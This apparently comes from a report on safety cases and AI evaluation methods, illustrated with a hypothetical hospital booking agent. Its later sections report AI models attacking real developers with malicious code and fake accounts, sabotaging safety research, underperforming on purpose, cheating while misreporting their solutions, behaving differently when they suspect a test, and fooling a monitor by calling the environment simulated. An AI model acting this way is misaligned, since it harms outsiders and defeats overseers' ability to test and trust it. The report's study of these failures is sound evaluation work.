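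Tests of other verified software show a similar pattern. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, on randomly generated programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. They traced the bugs they found to violated assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

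The same blog post describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. Most of the library is the work of an AI agent: *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions with Claude Code over two months. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that a second AI agent would not know that the code was verified, and asked it to find bugs. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. After 105,823,818 runs it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two other bugs:

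- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, could reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it. The runtime is part of the trusted base.
- A file of 156 bytes could crash the library by claiming to contain an enormous amount of data. The bug was in the part of the library that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything.

Both bugs were outside the proofs, as this view predicts. But the result is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. The tools tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, and the agent credited Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors with or without a theorem about compression. A user who heard that the library was "verified" would also probably have assumed that the verification covered opening an archive.

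Readers misunderstand proofs despite good documentation. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although one of the top search results explained why the proofs guarantee no such thing. Even the computer scientist Benjamin Pierce needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

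An assumption can also be too broad to serve as a useful warning. Murray and van Oorschot describe the row-hammer attack, in which a program changes a memory cell without writing to it. Verified systems had relied on the implicit assumption that this was impossible. The statement "the hardware works as the model predicts" covers row-hammer, but it also covers every other way the hardware could depart from the model. The statement is logically exact, but a reader could not have used it to foresee the attack.

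Sometimes nobody states the assumption. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied tools meant to prove that an image classifier is robust, meaning that no change to an image within a small limit will alter the classifier's answer. The tools treat arithmetic as exact, but real computers round the result of each step. Earlier research had rarely discussed this difference.

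Jia and Rinard showed how to exploit rounding errors. They dimmed an image until the tool could only just certify it, then searched the permitted range for the version that came closest to changing the classifier's answer. They made tiny random changes to that version until rounding errors changed the answer. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, including at least one for each way of running the network, they found a misclassified image that the tool had ruled out.

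Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness for slightly larger changes than the claim requires does not guarantee a fix, because rounding can have a much larger effect in some networks. They recommend that tools which do account for rounding state exactly which ways of running the network their results cover. Otherwise, a hospital that moved a verified network to faster hardware would not know that the proof no longer covered it.

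### Extending the approach to AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose applying this kind of reasoning to an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability of harm under that model.

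They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. For example, someone could hide a trigger for bad behaviour so well that finding it would require breaking a cryptographic code. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also rest on assumptions about the world. A self-driving car's record of a million safe miles may no longer apply once human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

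The world model is necessary because harm depends on what happens after the system acts. Without one, a developer can prove only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that the filter refuses certain requests. To prove that the agent rarely causes a serious delay in treatment, the developer would need a model of how clinics schedule scans, which scans are urgent and what patients do when they receive a message.

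People are hard to model, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof doesn't always have to predict what they do. The world model can allow a whole range of behaviour, and the verifier can check that the system is safe for all of it. The proof about the filter, for example, covers every request the agent might make, so it holds whatever patients type.

One objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately, so the proof would only move the gap from the AI system to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

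They first say that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system will meet the specification with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but it requires a very accurate model. If each of the booking agent's 3.65 million conversations in a year counts as a step, 95 percent confidence in the whole year requires the model to be wrong in no more than about one conversation in 70 million. To establish that by comparing the model with real conversations, the hospital would need more than 200 million comparisons without an error, which would take nearly 60 years. It could be that confident sooner only if engineers had some other reason to trust the model, as they do for well-understood physical systems.

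The researchers also argue that an AI system could pose a catastrophic danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This may be right about the most extreme dangers, but such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can check. An agent could also cause less extreme harm, such as by booking a scan for the wrong month, without being able to carry out complicated plans reliably.

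Their strongest reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so people can examine them, and monitor them while the system runs. For example, the hospital could raise an alarm whenever an appointment changes without a matching request through the filter, which would reveal the overnight import job. This benefit depends on how the developer builds the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and they place a simulator that is itself an opaque trained system near the bottom. Its assumptions would be no easier to read than those of the AI system it was supposed to check.

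Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. They would allow several specifications at once, or parts that AI writes and people audit. Engineers can write a good specification by hand for a narrow property, such as which clinic's records a program may change, but doctors would have to agree on what counts as serious before anyone could specify "no serious delay to treatment". The booking system had no field that recorded the slots for blood tests, so those slots would probably be missing from both the world model and the specification.

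Some researchers also try to prove what a neural network computes, but most proofs available to developers today concern the software around it. The booking agent's developer can therefore use this approach for the filter and the database long before anyone can use it for the whole hospital.

### Formalising the whole safety argument

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed twenty papers that proposed writing all or part of a safety case's argument in formal logic, which might make its assumptions explicit and let a computer check it. None of the papers gave substantial evidence that doing so was beneficial, or even that it would solve a problem that real safety cases have.

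A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the words mean the same thing throughout. Graydon illustrates this with a fictional company called the Desert Bank. A logic program takes the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are beside rivers, and concludes that the Desert Bank is beside a river. A person sees at once that the two premises use "bank" in different senses.

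The booking agent's file could contain the same kind of error, because "user" means an account in the proof about the filter but a person in the hospital's claim. A computer would accept the argument that since only the user can change her appointments, and the former wife is the user, nobody else can cancel her appointment. But her former husband can cancel it with her password.

Errors of meaning and relevance may be more common than errors of logic. Graydon cites a review by William Greenwell and colleagues, who found 45 instances of faulty reasoning in three real safety arguments. The most common kind, with 16 instances, was giving reasons that did not suit the claim. None of the seven kinds they found was strictly a matter of logical form, so a proof checker would not necessarily have caught any of them.

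Formal logic also has the drawback that managers, doctors and many engineers cannot read it. Rushby suggests that automatic checking could leave human reviewers more time for questions that need judgement, but he presents this as a hypothesis, and Graydon proposes experiments to test it. Researchers could count the logical errors that human reviewers miss, measure how long it takes to formalise an argument, and compare how well people from different professions understand the formal and ordinary versions.

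## The view that written safety arguments can hide gaps

People usually write safety arguments, whether in formal logic or plain English, to show that a system is safe. Sceptics think this aim distorts the work, because an author who needs a particular conclusion looks for evidence to support it, and colleagues who want the system in service have little reason to object. Readers will struggle to notice what is missing from a document that is hundreds of pages long. The document may even do harm, because people stop looking for a danger when they believe somebody has already dealt with it.

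The standard example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force flew for about 40 years. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the safety case for the British government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) described what followed in a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of refuelling, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died.

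Fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank through a valve, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The valve and the duct were both working as designed, but design changes between about 1969 and 1989 had left them dangerously close together.

A safety case should have caught this. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases of the work from 2001, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which the regulator wrote partly to prevent a repetition, lists some of the errors:

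- The authors wrote that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. It had neither.
- They wrote that the duct was in use only while the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight.

The first error shows how a safety case can be worse than having none. The Military Aviation Authority points out that a reader who believed in the suppression system had less reason to think hard about fire. The booking agent's file would have the same effect if it said that a clerk approves every postponed scan when the hospital had never given anyone that job.

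An engineer who worked on the aircraft could have corrected all three errors. But nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site.

### How the open hazards reached the customer

BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them, and more than 30 percent "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire risk from the duct.

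According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems gave the customer the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, it had recommended only vague "further work".

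However, BAE Systems' written reports did record the gaps. The ministry's team did not read those reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of them. The team then had to rate the outstanding risks itself, and it rated H73 "tolerable".

The accident suggests that listing gaps may not be enough. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft had been listed as unresolved two years earlier. The people who could have acted on it relied on a presentation instead of the list, and when they considered the hazard, they misjudged it. A hospital manager who received the booking agent's one-page summary could make the same mistake even if the full file listed every gap.

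In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. The statement does not address the report's finding that the company had deliberately withheld the number of open hazards.

### The method or its use

Haddon-Cave blamed how people had used safety cases. He called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, shorten them, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases". *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) still describes safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them properly.

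Good evidence supports this diagnosis. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. No method works if the customer doesn't read the results. The Nimrod safety case was also an unusually hard test, because the people writing it were trying to reconstruct an argument for an aircraft that others had designed decades earlier. Haddon-Cave agreed with two York safety engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that such reconstruction is counter-productive.

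But similar misuse kept happening elsewhere. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally. Some were long enough to have a "thud factor", some gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and many were "self-fulfilling" because their authors argued that a system was safe without examining why it might not be. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, several years before the Nimrod accident. When competent organisations in different industries misuse a method in the same way, the method probably makes that misuse easy.

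The diagrams described earlier can help hide gaps. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also cites an article by Kelly, who helped develop the notation. Kelly describes how an author can state in a box that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, then refer the reader to the hazard log. The box looks complete even if many entries in the log are still open.

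This evidence doesn't show how often safety cases fail, because inquiries follow accidents and so uncover bad safety cases much more often than good ones. If a safety case had led an engineer to move a fuel valve in time, there would have been no accident to investigate.

### Searching for hazards instead

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who helped run the 27-version software experiment, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Two of her objections, as Hawkins summarises them, are that authors begin by presuming the system is safe, which encourages confirmation bias, and that they often try to provide assurance after the design is complete. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she also warns of a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so, and gives the Nimrod as an example.

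Her alternative is to put the effort into finding hazards and designing them out. In a slide presentation, Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, complains that safety work starts too late, concentrates on compliance and considers only the technical parts of a system. Her own technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with the losses that people want to prevent. Engineers then list the commands that people and machines in the system can give, and ask how each command could lead to a loss:

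- Nobody gives the command when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it in circumstances that make it dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

One of the booking agent's commands is "move this appointment". An engineer who asked when that would be dangerous would soon think of urgent scans, which are not among the developer's three hazards. The engineer would learn about the slots for blood tests only if a nurse were there to answer the questions.

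The Nimrod safety case partly supports Leveson. It did not identify the danger of fuel overflowing from the valve and running back into the compartment. Crews had already seen fuel re-enter the fuselage this way, so a better search should have found the hazard. But the safety case did identify H73. For that hazard, someone needed to complete the assessment, and someone else needed to refuse to sign until it was complete. Even with a better search for hazards, a safety case still needs a clear record of what remains open and a customer who reads it.

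Defenders of safety cases dispute how much bias they cause. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor wrote that good assessors work the same way with or without safety cases, and that some companies submit the same material to regulators that require safety cases and to those that don't. The contributor saw no sign of systematic bias, but this is one person's experience, and a bias shared by all assessors would be hard for any of them to see. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports the opposite view, that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

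Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method in *Safety Cases*. They reject as a false premise the criticism that authors write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also admit that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, consisting mostly of interviews and accounts of successful projects. They add that few safety activities have better evidence, so critics should compare safety cases with a specific alternative. By that standard, the Nimrod accident is not evidence that Leveson's approach is better, because nobody tried it on the same aircraft.

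### What practitioners do

If people who write safety arguments tend to find what they are looking for, it matters a great deal how they check their own work. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked about this in interviews with the 19 practitioners mentioned earlier, who had a low opinion of numerical methods. The practitioners had worked on safety cases and similar arguments for cars, aircraft, railways, weapons and other systems, and averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Twelve said that they or their organisations wrote such arguments to comply with a standard, regulation or contract.

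All 19 practitioners relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had looked for defeaters and nine had used checklists, but only two had applied a numerical method to a real system. One practitioner worried that the profession trusts peer review too much. The Nimrod safety case justifies that worry, since its gaps were missed even though it had an independent adviser.

The practitioners most often avoided other methods because of the extra work, a reason 13 of them mentioned. A large safety case can have about 500 elements, and one numerical method requires four numbers for each piece of evidence at the bottom of the argument. Twelve complained of poor guidance. Ten found the results of numerical methods hard to interpret, and nine doubted whether they could trust the assessment. Seven described safety culture problems, including organisations that avoid assessments because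 the results might create more work.

One respondent's organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product. When it looked for defeaters for the first time, it found about 25 problems it had missed, about a dozen of which had no easy fix. This supports the sceptics, because the earlier safety cases had hidden those problems, but it also suggests that authors can find many such problems by looking for defeaters.

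Only six of the 19 people interviewed said they had used the results of such checks to support a decision to deploy a system. Fourteen had used them to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system. The checks may have influenced other decisions too, since the interviewers counted only the uses that people mentioned. The sample was also small and came from the researchers' own contacts, who may think better of safety cases than most engineers do.

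### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a different reason to doubt that verified safety cases are the right goal for AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. For example, companies report results on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

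Cotra thinks outside groups could usefully check safety cases, but that it is too early to make this the priority. She wants companies and independent investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first. Investigators would form hypotheses about what might go wrong, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so readers could reach their own conclusions.

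She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and publish only a favourable verdict.

The Nimrod case supports her argument about outsiders. The people who wrote and approved the safety case all assumed the aircraft was safe, while the engineers who knew about the leaks could not easily see the document. Publishing the booking agent's test transcripts would let outsiders check them, and the patients are simulated, so they have no privacy to protect.

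Cotra acknowledges that investigators have too little time to publish everything and that companies will require some redactions to protect their intellectual property. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Readers must still trust that investigators are not lying, but they no longer have to trust every judgement.

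Cotra's proposal works best alongside a short argument that lists the evidence for each claim and the gaps that remain. Without such an argument, the published evidence would be another unexplained pile of documents, like those Kelly found in many safety cases.

### Whether a list of gaps changes decisions

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how a list of gaps changes what decision-makers do. The most direct test would be to give hospital safety officers the booking agent's file, with a list of gaps in half of the copies, and compare how many officers in each group approve the agent, restrict it or ask for more work. Researchers could also vary where the list appears, since a count of open hazards on the first page might have more effect than the same count in an appendix.

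That experiment would show whether lists change decisions, but researchers would have to follow real systems to learn whether the new decisions are better. Habli and colleagues sketch a study of this kind for aircraft software. It would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. The researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to measure how well engineers understood how software could contribute to hazards. They would then count the safety incidents caused by software over five years.

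Habli and colleagues expect the benefit of a more rigorous argument to depend on the system. It might make little difference to familiar software for wheel brakes but prevent incidents in an aircraft that taxis by itself. They admit that a study to test this would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. They consider observing one real project more practical, though it cannot show what would have happened without the safety case.

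Organisations could collect some evidence more easily from their own records. For each gap, they could note whether it led to a design change, a restriction, a delay or nothing, and who made that decision. The practitioner whose organisation found 25 problems gave a rough account of this kind, but from memory and for one organisation. The Nimrod inquiry gave a much more detailed account of how the ministry's team received an unresolved fire hazard and kept the aircraft flying.

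## How far a clean evaluation reaches beyond what was tested

The five views differ partly over whether a system's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. Anyone who calculates a failure rate from clean tests assumes that it does. Those who pursue doubts want a reason to believe it, and sceptics suspect that many people who write safety cases never considered the question.

It is reasonable to assume that a clean evaluation holds beyond what was tested if several conditions are met. The tests have to sample the situations the system will meet, and the testers have to bring out everything the model can do. The model has to behave the same way when it detects signs that it is being tested. The scorer has to catch failures, and the customer has to deploy the same system the developer tested. An evaluator who cannot show that one of these conditions holds should report the gap specifically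 enough for a reader to act on it.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that a model had attacked real people during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given internet access to the model, which ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

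*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the developer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm. At a rate of 9 in 43 runs, a tester who ran the exercise three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

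Two earlier assessments tested for sabotage, not attacks on outsiders during a hacking exercise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and confirmed no instance. In a later round of tests, Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, actively continued sabotage 7 percent of the time. UK AISI urged caution about that round because models increasingly recognised tests and the tests had "limited coverage of misaligned behaviours".

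Anthropic's audits had a similar gap. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after a configuration error connected a hacking exercise to the internet. Anthropic says that before release it had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic could describe this gap precisely only after the incidents.

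### Tests that resemble real use

A test can cover the same subject matter as real use but differ in ways that change the result, such as by asking a model about an action instead of giving it the chance to act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulator and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every sample. The booking agent's developer therefore could not rely on asking the agent whether it would ever cancel a stranger's appointment.

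The length of a task also matters. Anthropic replayed its own Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40 percent when it was three turns old. A short test would mostly measure how the model acts just after a reminder, whereas a patient who spends half an hour rearranging several appointments would leave the reminder several turns back.

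Even tests of the same kind of behaviour can give very different rates. Anthropic ran 150 simulations of a hacking exercise and counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
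|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The broader definition of harm probably explains some of the difference. Mythos 5 did worst of the three on both tests, but a reader who saw only one column would form a very different opinion of Opus 5. Anthropic cautions that its rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the simulations tries to provoke bad behaviour. It also says it does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. The comparison between models is therefore more likely to hold in real use than the percentages are.

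Some behaviour may appear only once a model is in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

Realism can also conflict with safety. UK AISI had allowed internet access in its evaluations to give models the tools that a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute has since tightened that access and begun monitoring evaluations as they run. These changes are sensible, but a model with restricted access may achieve less than it would if a criminal were using it, so evaluators should report the restriction along with the result.

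For the booking agent, a useful statement about sampling would name the missing cases:

> We simulated adults writing in English, in conversations of at most 20 messages. We included no twins, no patients who attend two clinics and no calendar errors, so the results are not evidence about those cases.

The hospital could then count its twins and two-clinic patients, which it could not do from a general warning that tests may not reflect real-world conditions.

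### Forecasting rare failures

A representative sample may still be too small to contain a rare failure. The 3/n bound counts each conversation only as a pass or a fail, so it gives the same result for an agent that never leaks and one that can leak but happened not to during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring how likely it was to produce a failure.

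A language model can answer the same query safely on most runs and harmfully on a few. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by running the query many times. For one specific harmful answer, the tester can instead calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each successive piece of the answer's text, which takes much less computation.

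Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. The researchers therefore use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Their method amounts to assuming that, for large n:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then calculate Q for a much larger n.

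Suppose the booking agent's developer reruns each of 1,000 simulated conversations many times and finds that one in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak, while the riskiest of the 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Running each conversation once would almost certainly have produced no leaks. The two chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so going from the riskiest in 100 conversations to the riskiest in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by three quarters. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase does the same. The riskiest of the hospital's 10,000 daily conversations would therefore have an exponent of −2.25, or about a 1 in 180 chance of a leak, and the riskiest in a year would have about a 1 in 12 chance.

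The hospital's limit applies to all conversations together, so the developer would also have to combine the smaller risks. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce one.

The method was tested on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. This improvement matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. But a tenfold error could still make an unacceptable risk look acceptable.

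The method depends on only ten queries, so unrepresentative ones can distort the forecast. The researchers checked it over increases of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 conversations to the hospital's annual total is a 3,650-fold increase. They mostly studied single answers, whose probabilities they could calculate with little compute. Rerunning an agent that reads records and uses tools over many steps would take much more.

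The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same mix. Attackers, however, may change their approach when they see what works. The developer should report these limits next to the forecast:

> We extrapolated from 1,000 conversations to 3.65 million, which is further than anyone has checked this method. The forecast covers only the kinds of patients we simulated.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

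Some safety claims, like DeepMind's argument about stealth, are about what a model cannot do. A failed attempt supports such a claim only if the testers gave the model a good chance to succeed. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos solved AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who allowed only one attempt would probably have seen a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

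A model might also deliberately underperform on an evaluation. The law firm CMS, in its summary *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), reports that AISI found models can sometimes do this when prompted to. AISI had no evidence at the time that models did it spontaneously, but the finding dates from late 2025 and concerns older models.

An evaluator should also report why a model did not take a harmful action. In the scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described such an attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, so it might have attacked if the attack had been easier. Two later OpenAI models did attack, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The researchers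 suggest that greater ability may partly explain the rise, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its figure hard to interpret.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Two of the models that Souly and colleagues tested for sabotage frequently refused to help with the safety research. A model that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs are weak evidence about how it would behave if it agreed.

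If the booking agent's developer tested whether the agent could change appointments at another clinic, its report could separate inability from unwillingness:

> In 50 one-hour attempts, the agent never changed another clinic's calendar. It tried and failed in 38 and declined in 12. We gave it no extra tools or training for the task.

The 38 failures would be a reason for the hospital to rely on the permission filter, because a more capable version of the agent might succeed where this one failed.

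### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better in a test than it would with real patients if it recognises the test, which is known as evaluation awareness. In the scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 2 percent of samples. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, 45 percent of its answers identified such a test. A model may therefore be able to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

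Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders much less often but suspected they were in an alignment evaluation much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

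Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward respecting boundaries. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. But Anthropic measured this in simulated scenarios too, so the experiment does not rule out that the extra training also made the model better at recognising tests.

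Counting how often a model mentions a possible test does not show how often the suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

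*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares how often models cheated on a task with and without a line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The paper describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison used one artificial task. If the effect were general, however, an evaluation that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could understate its cheating almost fivefold.

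A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when its reasoning treated the environment or the people in it as fake. That belief was correct, so the model might have been more careful with real people. But in the AISI incident, it described a real maintainer as simulated and went ahead with an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

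For the booking agent, suspicion probably matters more for deception than for honest mistakes, such as confusing two twins. The developer could run the same conversations with and without a sentence announcing a test, and report the difference:

> The agent falsely reported a change in 12 of 1,000 conversations, and in 3 of 1,000 when we announced a test. Our other results may therefore understate deception. We do not know how often the agent suspects a test without mentioning it.

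### Scorers that miss failures

How much a clean result rules out also depends on the scorer. If the scorer misses a fraction m of leaks, n clean conversations rule out only leak rates above about 3/(n(1 − m)). With 3,000 clean conversations, a scorer that missed half the leaks would double this limit from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

Evaluators can estimate m by running the scorer on known failures. UK AISI did this for a monitor that looks for cheating, using examples people had identified by hand. It still presents the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The estimate depends on those examples, which would not include a new kind of cheating.

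Many scorers are language models, and they can rely too heavily on the tested model's account of events. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on its Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

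People can make the same mistake. peralice first thought that a grader had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, then found that the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match its code. Anthropic's July report on its own incidents concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation, but the company later said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said about their beliefs. The booking agent's oracle should likewise compare each reported change with the calendar instead of trusting the agent's report.

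The developer could plant leaks in old transcripts to measure how many the oracle catches:

> The oracle caught 46 of 50 planted leaks and missed four phone numbers. We planted only names, phone numbers and addresses, so we do not know whether it would detect a leaked diagnosis.

### A search that missed an incident

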